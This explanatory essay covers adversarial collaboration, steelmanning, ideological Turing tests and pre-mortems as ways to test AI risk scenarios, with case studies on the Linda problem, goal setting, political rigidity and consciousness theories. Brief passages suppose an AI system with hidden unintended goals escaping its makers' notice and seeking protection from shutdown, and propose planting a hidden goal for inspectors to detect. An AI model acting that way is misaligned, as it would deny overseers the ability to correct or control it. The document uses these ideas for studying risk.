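# Adversarial Collaboration, Steelmanning, Ideological Turing Tests and Pre-Mortems for Testing AI Scenarios

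## What does it mean to test an AI scenario against its opponents?

Adversarial collaboration, steelmanning, the ideological Turing test and the pre-mortem are structured ways to test a belief against serious doubts. Most of them were developed outside artificial intelligence, in disputes over psychology experiments, in political argument and in project planning. People who study the risks of advanced AI adopted them in the 2020s because informed people in that field disagree widely. In a 2023 collaboration on AI risk, one camp estimated about a 20% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a comparable collapse by 2100, and the other estimated a chance near 0.1%.

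An AI scenario is a step-by-step account of how AI development could go. Unlike a forecast that only gives the probability of an outcome, it describes the steps leading there, so a reader can doubt them one at a time. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) followed a fictional company from one model to the next and tried to be "as concrete and quantitative as possible". A scenario need not be what its writers most expect. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, described it in *Introducing AI 2027* as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that he thought events would more probably go slower.

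### A scenario in four steps

Here is a much shorter scenario, invented for illustration:

1. A company automates its own AI research, so that AI systems do nearly all the work of building their successors.
2. The resulting system has goals its makers did not intend.
3. The makers do not notice in time.
4. Society (governments, other companies, the public) fails to respond before people lose control of the system.

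The probability of the whole chain is the product of the steps, each taken on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened:

$$P(\text{all four}) = P(1) \times P(2 \mid 1) \times P(3 \mid 1,2) \times P(4 \mid 1,2,3)$$

Suppose the author gives the four steps probabilities of 70%, 50%, 40% and 50%. None of these sounds far-fetched, yet their product is 7%. A skeptic who accepts the other three estimates but gives the unintended goals only 5% arrives at 0.7%. They differ tenfold about the ending but agree on three of the four steps, which is a good reason to argue about the steps rather than the ending. The 7% is also the chance of this one route only. People might lose control of AI in some other way, so the total risk could be higher.

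### Why authors are badly placed to find the faults

People who read a story like this one do not usually multiply the probabilities of its events. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) showed that they tend instead to find a more detailed story more likely, even though two events together can never be more probable than either of them alone. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The others estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47%, more than three times as high, for the invasion plus the suspension.

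No single analyst in Istanbul contradicted himself, since each saw only one version. Someone reading a scenario is in the same position, because they see the full story without the bare outcome to compare it with.

Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is *given* its cause than how likely cause and effect are together, and that the first estimate, which is higher, then raises the second. A reader of the four-step scenario may well think that society would struggle to contain a system whose wrong goals nobody had noticed. That judgment concerns only the last step, but it can easily influence the reader's impression of the whole scenario. In Tversky and Kahneman's experience, an added cause raised an estimate most when it explained the outcome well, seemed fairly likely and would not have come to mind unprompted. A good scenario writer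 looks for such causes. The LessWrong article *Conjunction Fallacy* makes this point to people who admire futurists, and asks them to count the details in their favourite's predictions.

Changing how the question is asked can reduce this error. In another of the 1983 experiments, students estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had suffered a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 *and* had suffered one. 65% wrongly gave the combination the higher figure. The error rate fell to 31% when students first estimated how many of the men were over 55, to 25% when they counted men out of a hundred instead of giving percentages, and to 11% when they did both. So it probably helps to write down a probability for each step of a scenario before giving one for the whole. It is less clear how much this helps with AI scenarios, because a hundred possible futures are harder to picture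 and count than a hundred men in a survey.

The same caution applies to the skeptic's scenarios. Tversky and Kahneman also warned that scenario thinking makes a plan seem more likely to succeed than it is, because success follows one smooth path while failure can happen in many ways, each of them unlikely. A story in which the company tests its system, finds the unwanted goals and removes them also depends on a series of steps.

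More than 100 people gave feedback on *AI 2027*, but how well a large group of readers tests a scenario depends on how they came to read it. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) reposts an argument by Philip Trammell about long chains of reasoning. People who find the first step weak leave, the rest hear the second step, and so on. Suppose 100 people start on the four-step scenario and one in five drops out at each step. About 41 believers reach the end. Each of the 59 who left rejected a step that four out of five listeners accepted, so every individual objection looks eccentric to those who remain. An author who asks those 41 for comments will get corrections of detail and few attacks on the steps, whether the conclusion is true or false.

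One reader of the post, Raemon, objected that the quality of the critics' arguments matters too. Raemon had spent about four years reading replies to the case for AI risk and became more worried because many failed even to address the main points. Noosphere89 agreed that bad criticism is some evidence for the thing criticised, but argued that when selection is this strong, we can learn only a little from who has been persuaded.

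Observers of the field have described conditions in which such a filter could operate. Ahmed and colleagues published an ethnography of the AI safety community in 2024, which *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises as showing close-knit networks, shared jargon and a risk of intellectual monoculture. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* similarly complains that researchers who built their own institutions outside academia may have lost some of its strengths along with its problems.

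Outsiders have often not read the case they reject. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that 63% of the AI experts it surveyed were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different final goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources or protection from being switched off. Experts who knew such concepts also worried more, and the paper suggests that skepticism may come from unfamiliarity more than from real disagreement. But Trammell's filter would produce the same correlation if people who found the opening argument weak stopped reading and so never learned the vocabulary. A survey taken at one moment cannot easily distinguish between these explanations.

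The remaining handicap is that feedback takes years, whereas a weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained. *AI 2027* made concrete predictions in the hope that people could "evaluate years later who was right". That is a sensible aim, but it doesn't help anyone who has to decide something now. A wrong prediction can also be hard to interpret. If a company automates its research three years later than a scenario predicted, the later steps may still follow. And confirmation of the last step would come too late to act on. Until events provide feedback, the best substitute is a person with a motive to find the mistakes now.

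### Four ways of using an opponent

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a test together, agree beforehand what each result would mean, and publish together, often with a neutral arbiter. This guards against tests that one side has rigged, perhaps without noticing. *Keep your enemies close* criticises scholars who pick definitions that shield their favoured theory from rejection. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* reports an adversarial collaboration on the conjunction effect, which took place because Ralph Hertwig suspected that some people had misread the word "and".

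Rob Bensinger's *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche* defines steelmanning as addressing the best form of an argument, even if the other person never put it that way. It is the opposite of attacking a straw man, and is meant to keep people from answering only the weak version of an objection. Someone defending the four-step scenario might enjoy refuting "we can just unplug it", but would learn more from answering the claim that companies lose money on misbehaving products and so will catch bad goals while the damage is still small.

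Steelmanning improves an opponent's argument, and the result may be one the opponent does not hold. The ideological Turing test (ITT) checks whether a person can state the view opponents actually hold. Bryan Caplan's *The Ideological Turing Test* adapts the idea from the test in which a machine tries to pass for a human. A person passes by stating an opposing view so well that its supporters cannot tell the writer from one of their own. Someone who fails has misunderstood the view, and because its supporters do the judging, people cannot certify their own fairness.

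A pre-mortem doesn't require an opponent. A group assumes that its plan or forecast has already failed, and the members write down why. For the four-step scenario, the group might suppose that it is 2040 and people are still firmly in control, then explain how that happened. The aim is to find ways of failing that nobody had imagined. One member might realise, say, that a shortage of computer chips could have stalled the automated research for a decade.

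### Cruxes, conditional forecasts and superforecasters

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's mind about a larger question. If two friends are arguing over whether to drive to the coast, and each would give way on learning whether the road is open, that question is their crux. In an AI example, suppose someone secretly plants an unwanted goal in a system and inspectors try to find it. A skeptic who doubts an AI scenario because she trusts inspection should become more worried if the inspectors usually fail. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) includes a prompt that has a language model list the sub-questions behind a forecast and keep those on which reasonable forecasters would disagree. People can also disagree sharply about a sub-question whose answer would change neither person's mind, which is presumably why the prompt also asks for the ones that would most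 shift the estimate.

A conditional forecast is the probability someone gives to one event on the assumption that another has happened. A cricket fan might put the chance of an abandoned match at 10%, and at 60% if it rains in the morning. The skeptic can treat her crux in the same way. Say she gives the four-step scenario a 6% chance if the inspectors fail and 1% if they succeed, and thinks failure has a 20% chance. Her overall figure then has to be

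$$0.2 \times 6\% + 0.8 \times 1\% = 2\%.$$

If she had been telling people 0.1%, her beliefs are inconsistent, and she can find that out without waiting for the inspectors.

A superforecaster is a generalist with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-range questions. One might be a retired engineer who has spent years answering questions such as whether a central bank will raise interest rates by June. Events she gives an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time, and she is better than most other forecasters at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Her record is good evidence that she will do well on the next question of that kind. It is much less certain that the skill extends to events decades away, and superforecasters made up most of the skeptical camp in the 2023 collaboration.

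### Understanding, improvement, agreement and accuracy

People who recommend these methods often hope for several benefits at once. The benefits can come apart.

Understanding means that each side can say what the other believes and where they disagree, or that an observer can do this for both sides. To that end, *Why They Disagree* (2025) analysed what leading optimists and pessimists about AI had said on a popular podcast. They disagreed mainly about forecasts and about cause and effect, and much less about moral values. Neither side took part in the analysis, so it could help an observer understand the dispute without bringing the two sides any closer.

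A scenario improves when its steps become specific enough to check, its hidden assumptions are stated, and missing routes are added. Finding faults is only the start. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams through a pre-mortem early in a year-long project. On average, the teams named 17.8 distinct reasons for failure and 16.7 remedies. Excessive complexity was among their main worries, yet surprisingly few teams went on to simplify their designs.

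Agreement means that the parties' beliefs move closer together. Kahneman wrote in *Adversarial Collaboration* that "People don't change their minds." In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) asked 29 scholars who had taken part in such projects whether their beliefs had changed. About 34% reported some change, 24% reported none, and the rest said that it was complicated. Most rated the work above their other publications and none rated it below, so they saw improvement without much change of belief. All of them had finished or nearly finished a project, and people whose collaborations collapsed might answer differently.

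Beliefs are accurate when they match what happens. Agreement does not establish accuracy, since two people can settle on the same wrong number. A single outcome does not establish it either, because if control is never lost, that fits a forecast of 20% nearly as well as one of 2%. Caplan thinks a position is less likely to be true if people can explain it correctly and still reject it, though he calls this an imperfect criterion. When both camps can explain each other's position and neither changes its mind, the criterion counts against both positions. A record of scored forecasts is stronger evidence, but it accumulates first on a scenario's early steps. Someone who correctly predicts when companies automate AI research has earned trust on that subject, but it is an open question how much of that trust should carry over to predictions about whether society would respond in time.

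## How does an adversarial collaboration work, and what has it achieved in science?

Scientists who disagree can often settle a question sooner than forecasters can, because they can run an experiment. But each side usually runs its own. One laboratory publishes a result, a rival publishes a conflicting result and a critique, and the first laboratory replies. A scholar who had tried both this exchange of articles and comments and an adversarial collaboration told Isch and colleagues that the exchange was "much more confrontational, much less constructive."

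### The procedure

Barbara Mellers, Ralph Hertwig and Daniel Kahneman printed a set of rules in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* in 2001, adapting an earlier protocol of Kahneman's. Together with the practice of other teams, the rules amount to this:

1. The opponents state their dispute in terms that both accept.
2. They choose an arbiter, a colleague whom both trust, to coordinate the work and referee disagreements.
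3. They design a first study together. If one side doubts the other's unpublished data, the study includes a replication.
4. Before anyone sees a result, each side names findings that would change its mind at least somewhat, and says how it would interpret findings that went against it. The arbiter records the answers.
5. The arbiter collects the data and keeps control of them. Everyone accepts in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and each side may propose one more.
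6. They publish a single article under all their names. If they still disagree, each writes a separate discussion, and the arbiter enforces a length agreed beforehand.

The fourth step most distinguishes this from ordinary joint research. People who dislike a result can nearly always find a reason to fault the experiment, drawing on the "fount of hindsight wisdom" described in the 2001 rules. A written prediction doesn't stop them from having second thoughts, but it does stop them from misremembering what they expected. The extra study in the fifth step then tests those second thoughts.

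Other rules let the arbiter publish with one opponent if the other stops cooperating, and say what happened. There are deadlines, because delay "is likely to breed discord", and the arbiter has the casting vote on where to publish. Some arbiters told Isch and colleagues that they had also paused heated meetings or negotiated with the two sides in separate email threads, and one said she had hidden the experimental conditions from herself until she had analysed the data and written up the results.

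In the 1980s Edwin Locke, a psychologist who studied goals at work, refereed an adversarial collaboration between two opponents, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman thought the method was new until Locke told them about this project, and they apologised to all three in an *Erratum* (2001).

### Latham and Erez on goal setting

Latham and Erez disagreed about whether people work harder towards a goal they helped set. Latham's experiments had found that participation made little difference to commitment or performance, while Erez's had found that it mattered. According to *It Was Science at Its Best*, the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology's look back at the 1988 study, they reviewed each other's experiments, then met with Locke and listed every difference that might explain the conflicting results.

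They started with five possible explanations for the difference in results. Erez's tasks seemed less important to the people doing them. Her participants set goals in groups of five or six, whereas Latham's set them with one supervisor or experimenter. Half of her participants had already chosen their own goal before she assigned them another. She worked in Israel and he worked in North America, where attitudes to group decisions may differ. Their instructions to participants also differed. Latham's experimenters thanked people for coming, explained who had employed the researchers, and called the goal "difficult but attainable", while Erez's told people what score to attain and how many minutes they had.

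Latham and Erez planned two experiments, with two more in reserve, and ran all four. The difference in their instructions explained why their earlier results conflicted. When an experimenter assigned a goal in Latham's friendly "tell and sell" manner, it worked as well as a goal that people had helped to set. The other differences had little or no effect, or changed people's commitment without changing their performance. Both researchers had reported their results correctly, but Erez had compared participation with a curt order, while Latham had compared it with a polite request.

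This adversarial collaboration went about as well as one can, partly because the dispute was about why two sets of experiments had produced different results, and the opponents could change one feature at a time until the difference disappeared. Even so, some disagreement remained, and each author wrote a separate commentary at the end.

### Kahneman and Hertwig on Linda

The 2001 dispute was about a question similar to the one Tversky and Kahneman had put to forecasters in Istanbul. Participants read about Linda, a 31-year-old philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination and has joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Most judged Linda more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judge by resemblance, and that Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than a typical one.

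Hertwig suspected that people were reading "and" as it is used in "invited friends and colleagues", which covers everyone in either group. Someone who reads "bank tellers and active feminists" that way is right to give a larger number for it than for "bank tellers". He had tested this in Munich by asking groups of 30 students about 1,000 women like Linda. On average, they estimated that 132 were bank tellers and 337 were "bank tellers and active feminists", but only 125 were "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement".

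Kahneman conceded that "and" could be ambiguous but doubted that it had misled his own participants. He and Hertwig both expected "who are" to remove the error, but Kahneman thought that this wording pushed readers towards the correct answer. They therefore added a phrase they disagreed about, "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement". Hertwig predicted that it would remove the error, and Kahneman predicted that the error would survive.

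Mellers ran the experiments. Each participant estimated how many of 100 women like Linda fitted one of the descriptions. What changed from one experiment to the next was the number of filler items, unrelated descriptions such as "high school teachers" that the same person also had to judge. These were the average estimates:

| Description | Experiment 1: one filler | Experiment 2: no filler | Experiment 3: five fillers, ranked first |
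|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers "and" feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers "and are" feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| Bank tellers "who are" feminists | 34.6 | 23.1 | not tested |

The first experiment contradicted Hertwig's predictions, and the "who are" result contradicted both men's. But a parallel story about James, a rebellious craftsman from a bohemian family who might or might not be a Republican, produced no error with any phrase. Hertwig used his extra study to remove the fillers, and the results then matched his predictions. Kahneman suspected that people think analytically when they judge a description on its own, but go back to judging by resemblance when they have to compare it with something else. He used his extra study to add more fillers and a ranking task, and the error appeared with both "and" and "and are", for James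 as well as Linda.

The results of each experiment favoured the man who had proposed it. They had discovered that the filler items mattered, which neither had set out to test, and they disagreed about what that meant. They had not agreed at the start, they wrote, "nor do they agree now". They argued that such a project should count as a success if it yields surprising results and new hypotheses to test. That standard seems fair here, even though it suits people who have failed to agree, because the filler effect gave later researchers something definite to look for.

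Twenty years later, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the work in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. They found the error with the Linda story and no evidence that an ambiguous "and" causes it, which favours Kahneman. They did not find the error with the James story, so the effect may depend a good deal on which story is used.

### Political ideology and rigid belief

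Psychologists have argued for decades about whether conservatives hold their beliefs more rigidly than liberals do. Some say they do, some say the two sides are about equally rigid, and some say people at both extremes are the rigid ones. Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*, brought together people who had published in support of each position. A moderator who had taken no side analysed the data.

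The team first had to decide what "rigid" meant. They point out that one well-known defence of the conservative-rigidity thesis used "rigid" or "rigidity" 23 times without defining it. They listed 44 ways researchers had measured rigidity and removed any that even one member thought flawed or biased. The only measure left was how far people change a belief when they see evidence for it.

Participants rated the accuracy of a political statement from 0 to 100, read evidence that supported it, and rated it again. The statements came in pairs with opposite slants, so one person might read that the US economy does better under Democratic presidents, and another that state economies do better under Republican governors. The team first tested a larger set on 2,012 people to choose fair statements and trusted sources. The two main studies had 2,455 and 3,726 participants, and the second recruited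 extra people from both political extremes.

Conservatives moved slightly less than liberals, with shifts of 17.7 points versus 20.4 in the first study and 12.8 versus 14.7 in the second. In the combined data, a person one standard deviation more conservative than average moved about one point less, and a person one standard deviation more extreme moved between 1 and 1.5 points less. Conservatism had no reliable link to rigidity when it was measured by people's attitudes to particular issues rather than by the political label they chose for themselves.

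All the authors accept these numbers, but they do not all draw the same conclusion, because they had decided not to fix in advance how large a difference would matter. They considered any threshold arbitrary and planned to weigh the results together afterwards. As a result, a supporter of the conservative-rigidity thesis can say that the difference appeared in both studies and in the expected direction, while a supporter of symmetry can say that it is too small to matter. If the team had agreed beforehand to treat a gap of less than five points as no difference, the same data would have supported symmetry. They did agree that sweeping claims about ideology and rigidity are probably unwarranted, and that researchers should study when people are rigid instead of who is. This was real progress for a field that had made strong claims in several directions, though it left the original dispute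 unresolved.

### Two theories of consciousness

The Cogitate Consortium, a group of researchers working with supporters of two leading theories of consciousness, wrote down its criteria. Supporters of global neuronal workspace theory think a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely in a burst of activity called ignition. They think the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a central part in this. Supporters of integrated information theory think consciousness is a network's capacity to influence itself, and that the relevant network is mainly towards the back of the cortex.

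*An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) set out a test of two theories of consciousness before the results appeared, and the leading theorists on both sides were co-authors. They helped to design the experiment, and neutral teams collected and analysed the data. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reported the results.

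In the experiment, 256 people looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, which stayed on a screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The researchers recorded 120 of them with functional MRI, which shows precisely where activity occurs, and 102 with magnetoencephalography, which shows precisely when. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls. Using three methods made it harder for a theory's supporters to blame a failed prediction on the instrument.

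| Question | Integrated information theory | Global neuronal workspace theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity reveal what a person sees? | At the back; frontal activity adds nothing | In the prefrontal cortex too | Both areas revealed the category (face or object). The direction a face was turned showed up clearly only at the back. Frontal activity added nothing. |
| What happens while the image stays visible? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the image | A prefrontal burst when the image appears and another when it vanishes | Some sites at the back tracked the duration. The prefrontal cortex responded when the image appeared, but none of 655 electrodes there showed the predicted pair of bursts. |
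| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, for as long as the image lasts | The prefrontal cortex and specialised visual areas, briefly | The measure chosen in advance supported neither theory. |

The missing second burst was the worst result for workspace theory. When an image vanishes, a person's experience changes, and on that theory the workspace should register the change. Weak equipment is unlikely to explain the absence, since the researchers detected second bursts in visual areas and strong first bursts in the prefrontal cortex. For integrated information theory, the worst result was the lack of lasting synchrony at the back of the brain. Its supporters can more plausibly blame the measurements, because only 12 electrodes happened to lie in the early visual areas that mattered for this prediction.

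Some results also supported each theory. Integrated information theory passed the test on duration. After the planned measure of connectivity failed, the team tried a second one and found brief links to the prefrontal cortex of the kind that workspace theorists expect. The article gave the neutral researchers' interpretation and left each camp's own to a supplement. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a later paper, concludes that neither theory's central prediction survived intact, and notes that workspace theorists have published their own reading of the data. Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves.

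The Cogitate Consortium says its project took seven years. It tested two theories of consciousness, but PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* reports that one author counted more than 200 in 2024. Some of the others share the failed predictions, so the results count against them too. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a further joint test of the two theories in monkeys and mice.

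### Do the participants change their minds?

Isch and colleagues wrote to 87 people who had worked on 18 adversarial collaborations, and 29 people from 13 of the projects replied. About ten of them (34%) reported some change of belief, and twelve (41%) said it was complicated. One respondent thought that people "just open [their minds] a little wider" rather than change them much.

People who reported a change of belief did not adopt their opponent's view. They said that both sides had moved about equally, or that the opponent had moved towards them. Five complained that the opponent had not moved far enough, and nobody said that the results favoured the other side.

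The sample makes even the 34% hard to interpret. The researchers searched mainly for published work, and although they found one project whose members had given up and published separately, no one who had abandoned a collaboration replied. If one person had walked out for every person who finished, and none of those who walked out had changed their minds, the true share would be 17%. The survey could also have missed the clearest defeats if people tend to leave when they see that they are losing, or if those who lost would rather not answer a survey about it. Scholars who suspect that their theory is weak may never agree to take part. The survey also relied on people's memories of their own beliefs, because nobody had measured those beliefs before and after the collaborations.

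Participants nevertheless valued the experience. Twenty-seven of the 29 said they would do it again, though nine of them only under particular conditions, such as a careful choice of opponent. The participants' most common advice was to choose opponents well, which is sensible but also suggests that the method works best on people who are already fairly open to persuasion.

### Peripheral tests and explained-away losses

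Opponents in an adversarial collaboration may agree only on a test that neither side much minds losing. Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this problem in *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, their plan for another joint test of consciousness theories. Every theory must predict something about the same experiment, and the search for one can lead to a minor question about how some neurons respond. The Cogitate project was open to this criticism because it tested where in the brain each theory locates consciousness, which a theorist could change while keeping the theory. It tested location because nobody knows how to test the mathematical core of either theory directly.

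Robinson and colleagues propose running several experiments, each testing a central claim of one theory, and recording how confident each side is about every prediction. Their own experiment tests one theory's claim that what people consciously see changes only when they actively sample the world, for instance by moving their eyes or shifting attention. A small target at the edge of vision can fade from awareness when a pattern moves around it. In one condition, participants then look towards where it was. In the other, they keep their eyes still while the display moves so that their eyes receive the same images. Supporters of the theory firmly predict that the target will reappear sooner in the first condition. Supporters of the two rival theories expect either the same result or no difference, and are less sure.

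Some invented numbers show why the confidence matters. Say that supporters of the theory give a sooner reappearance a 95% chance and a rival gives it 60%. If it happens, the odds shift towards the theory by a factor of only

$$\frac{0.95}{0.60} \approx 1.6.$$

If it doesn't happen, the factor is

$$\frac{0.05}{0.40} = \frac{1}{8},$$

so the odds move eightfold against the theory. The experiment is dangerous for one theory and nearly harmless for the others, which need experiments of their own. This seems a good answer to the first worry. Its drawback is that Robinson and colleagues ask everyone to withhold judgment until all the experiments are finished and combined, and a side that has lost the first one will be glad to wait. In December 2025 they were still collecting data.

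The second worry is that people who lose will explain the loss away. No one in the survey admitted to losing, so this evidently can happen. But an arbiter of several projects told Isch and colleagues that no result so far had *warranted* a complete change of mind, because both sides usually turned out to have exaggerated. If the evidence is mixed, it is reasonable to change one's mind only a little. It is harder to see how mixed evidence could favour respondents' own sides as often as they believed. When the results do favour one opponent, the other should sometimes be able to say so.

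Isch and colleagues suggest recording beliefs and their implications more fully beforehand, and recruiting people who support a theory but haven't built a career on it. Neither measure can force a theorist to give up, but a published prediction lets everyone else see when the theorist backs away from it. A student choosing between theories of consciousness can compare what workspace theorists predicted in 2023 with how they later explained the missing burst, and decide whether the explanation is good. Such onlookers probably get much of the benefit of these projects.

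### When no experiment can be run

People who disagree about whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 can still state their dispute clearly and find an arbiter, but they run into trouble at the third step. Latham and Erez found the source of their conflict by changing one thing at a time, and Hertwig could remove the filler items and run the experiment again. Nobody can rerun the century with a different company in the lead.

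Some steps of a scenario can already be tested by experiment. For example, opponents can plant an unwanted goal in an AI system and see whether inspectors find it. The worry about peripheral tests is stronger here, because today's system has to stand in for one that doesn't exist yet. If the inspectors fail, a skeptic can say that later inspectors will have better tools. If they succeed, a worried researcher can say that later systems will be better at hiding. Either may be right, so they need to say beforehand how much a result from today's systems should count.

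For the other steps, the opponents have to choose earlier events to watch for, as the skeptics and worried experts did in their 2023 project on AI risk. Their predictions become conditional forecasts of the catastrophe, one for each way the earlier event could turn out. The arbiter spends less time guarding data and more on wording, so that nobody can argue in 2030 about whether AI systems have "automated" a company's research. The opponents can no longer follow the rule about working quickly, because they can publish their forecasts and reasons straight away but can't report a result until the events have happened. By then, some of the decisions that depended on the result will have been made.

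## When does strengthening an opponent's argument help?

An author who can't run an experiment or wait until 2040 can still test a scenario alone by steelmanning, which means strengthening an objection and then trying to answer it. This is risky because the same person writes both sides.

### Charity, Rapoport's rules and steelmanning

People often confuse steelmanning with two older practices. One is the principle of charity, which philosophers use to work out what a speaker means. If a neighbour calls a jazz record "cool", listeners don't think she means its temperature, because they choose the sense that makes her remark reasonable. *A New Approach to Charity* credits the name to Neil Wilson. Skeptic Ink's *Against Steelmanning* (2018) says that charity settles an ambiguity in the speaker's favour, whereas a steelmanner deliberately edits the argument, even if it was already clear.

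Suppose a skeptic says that no company will release a dangerous AI system. A charitable reader takes her to mean that no company will do so knowingly, if her words allow that reading. A steelmanner might add an argument she never gave, such as that insurers would refuse to cover the company.

The other practice is a set of rules that the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Seven Tools for Thinking*, took from the game theorist Anatol Rapoport. A critic should do these things in order:

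1. Restate the other person's position so clearly, vividly and fairly that they reply, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way."
2. List the points of agreement, especially any that most people would not share.
3. Mention anything learned from the other person.
4. Only then criticise.

Dennett thought that critics enjoy hunting for hidden contradictions, and that a critic who is sure the opponent is confused will settle for an uharitable reading that is easy to attack but irrelevant. He found the rules hard to follow himself.

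Younis (2026) points out in *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success* that the first rule requires only a fair and clear restatement. The restatement may improve the wording, but the argument's owner must still recognise the argument as their own. Some writers treat the rule as steelmanning, but a steelman doesn't have to meet that condition.

### What have experiments tested?

Dennett predicted that people whose views had been restated in this way would be "a receptive audience" for criticism. Younis tested something close to this in three experiments, each with 200 participants. The participants read six short exchanges about which of two charities to support. One speaker gave two arguments for the first charity. The other restated those arguments accurately, distorted them or ignored them, and then always gave the same argument for the second charity.

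Participants rated a speaker who distorted the arguments 0.39 points less trustworthy and 0.74 points less reasonable, on seven-point scales, than one who restated them accurately. But restating the arguments accurately had no significant advantage over ignoring them, and neither restating nor distorting them significantly affected which charity participants favoured.

This was a weak test of Dennett's prediction. The participants were onlookers, but his prediction was about the person whose view is restated. The accurate restatements also fell short of the kind that person would thank you for, since a separate group had rated their accuracy at only 4.88 out of 7 on average.

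None of the speakers strengthened an argument, so these experiments don't directly test steelmanning, and very little other research does. *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity* (2025) found that writing from the opposite side of an issue shifted people's own stance. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) had some participants argue against their own political views with an AI, then measured how they felt about opponents. Both studied attitudes rather than accuracy, and people can change their minds and be wrong. There seems to be no experiment on whether people who repair objections end up with more accurate beliefs than people who only read them, so the case for steelmanning still rests on argument. Researchers could test this without much difficulty by giving forecasters questions that will resolve within a few months, asking half the forecasters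 to strengthen the case against their own answers, and scoring everyone afterwards.

### Bensinger and Davis

In *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche* (2022), Bensinger calls steelmanning "a useful niche skill" that people should leave out of most arguments. He argues that what another person believes is a question of fact, and that someone trying to be generous is liable to get it wrong. He thinks "charity" is a worse term, because people use it both for being friendly and for describing others' beliefs accurately, which even a very friendly reader can fail to do.

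Bensinger quotes two people whose arguments others had steelmanned. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, complained that steelmanned versions of his arguments "rarely resemble my actual views". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, thought steelmanning was for people who had met only a bad popular version of an idea, and didn't think it was how to treat a person one respects. For example, someone who has heard about quantum mechanics only from the wellness author Deepak Chopra should try to imagine what a physicist might say before dismissing it.

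Zack M. Davis, in *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* (2024), replies that he usually wants to learn about the world, and much less often about someone else's view of it. He couldn't pass for a believer in extrasensory perception and doesn't think learning to do so is worth his time. But if repairing a flawed criticism of his ideas exposes a real weakness in them, he learns something he would have missed by refuting the original. Programmers routinely do something similar when they accept a colleague's suggested code change with alterations. Davis also doesn't want critics to have to prove that they understand him before they speak, since that would make it harder for them to point out his mistakes.

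Bensinger and Davis agree about more than the titles of their posts suggest. Bensinger wants people to learn about the subject itself and recommends steelmen for thinking "outside the box". Davis concedes that some people make an argument worse when they believe they are improving it, and that they should then try to restate the original. A commenter on Davis's post suggests that steelmanning is best for positions rather than for people. One needs the best arguments available, whoever holds them, to find out whether a company could lose control of its AI, but a particular economist's own arguments to find out why she puts the risk at 0.1%.

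Their real disagreement is about what to do in an ordinary conversation, where both questions are open. Yudkowsky's advice was to think up better arguments without involving the other person. Davis thinks this wastes what the other person knows, because two people who notice different flaws can take turns improving an argument until it is better than either could have made it alone. That works only if each of them understands the argument they are improving, so the right default depends on how often people misunderstand each other, which neither Bensinger nor Davis quantifies.

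For disputes about AI risk, Bensinger's default looks safer. Davis's programmers share a language and can run the code to see whether a change broke it. An economist and an AI safety researcher may use "goal" or "control" in different senses for an hour without noticing.

### How repairs go wrong

The post *in favor of steelmanning* (2023) gives an example in which the author is sad and a friend recommends getting a dog. The author doesn't much like dogs and isn't moved by hearing how joyful they are, but decides to get a cat after the friend mentions that a dog makes the house feel less empty. This is a good use of the friend's argument, but it would be a mistake to report that the friend recommends cats.

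The author accepts this, and compares a steelman to fan fiction about another person's idea. *Dangers of steelmanning / principle of charity* similarly advises people to treat an argument they have repaired as their own and not attribute it to anyone else.

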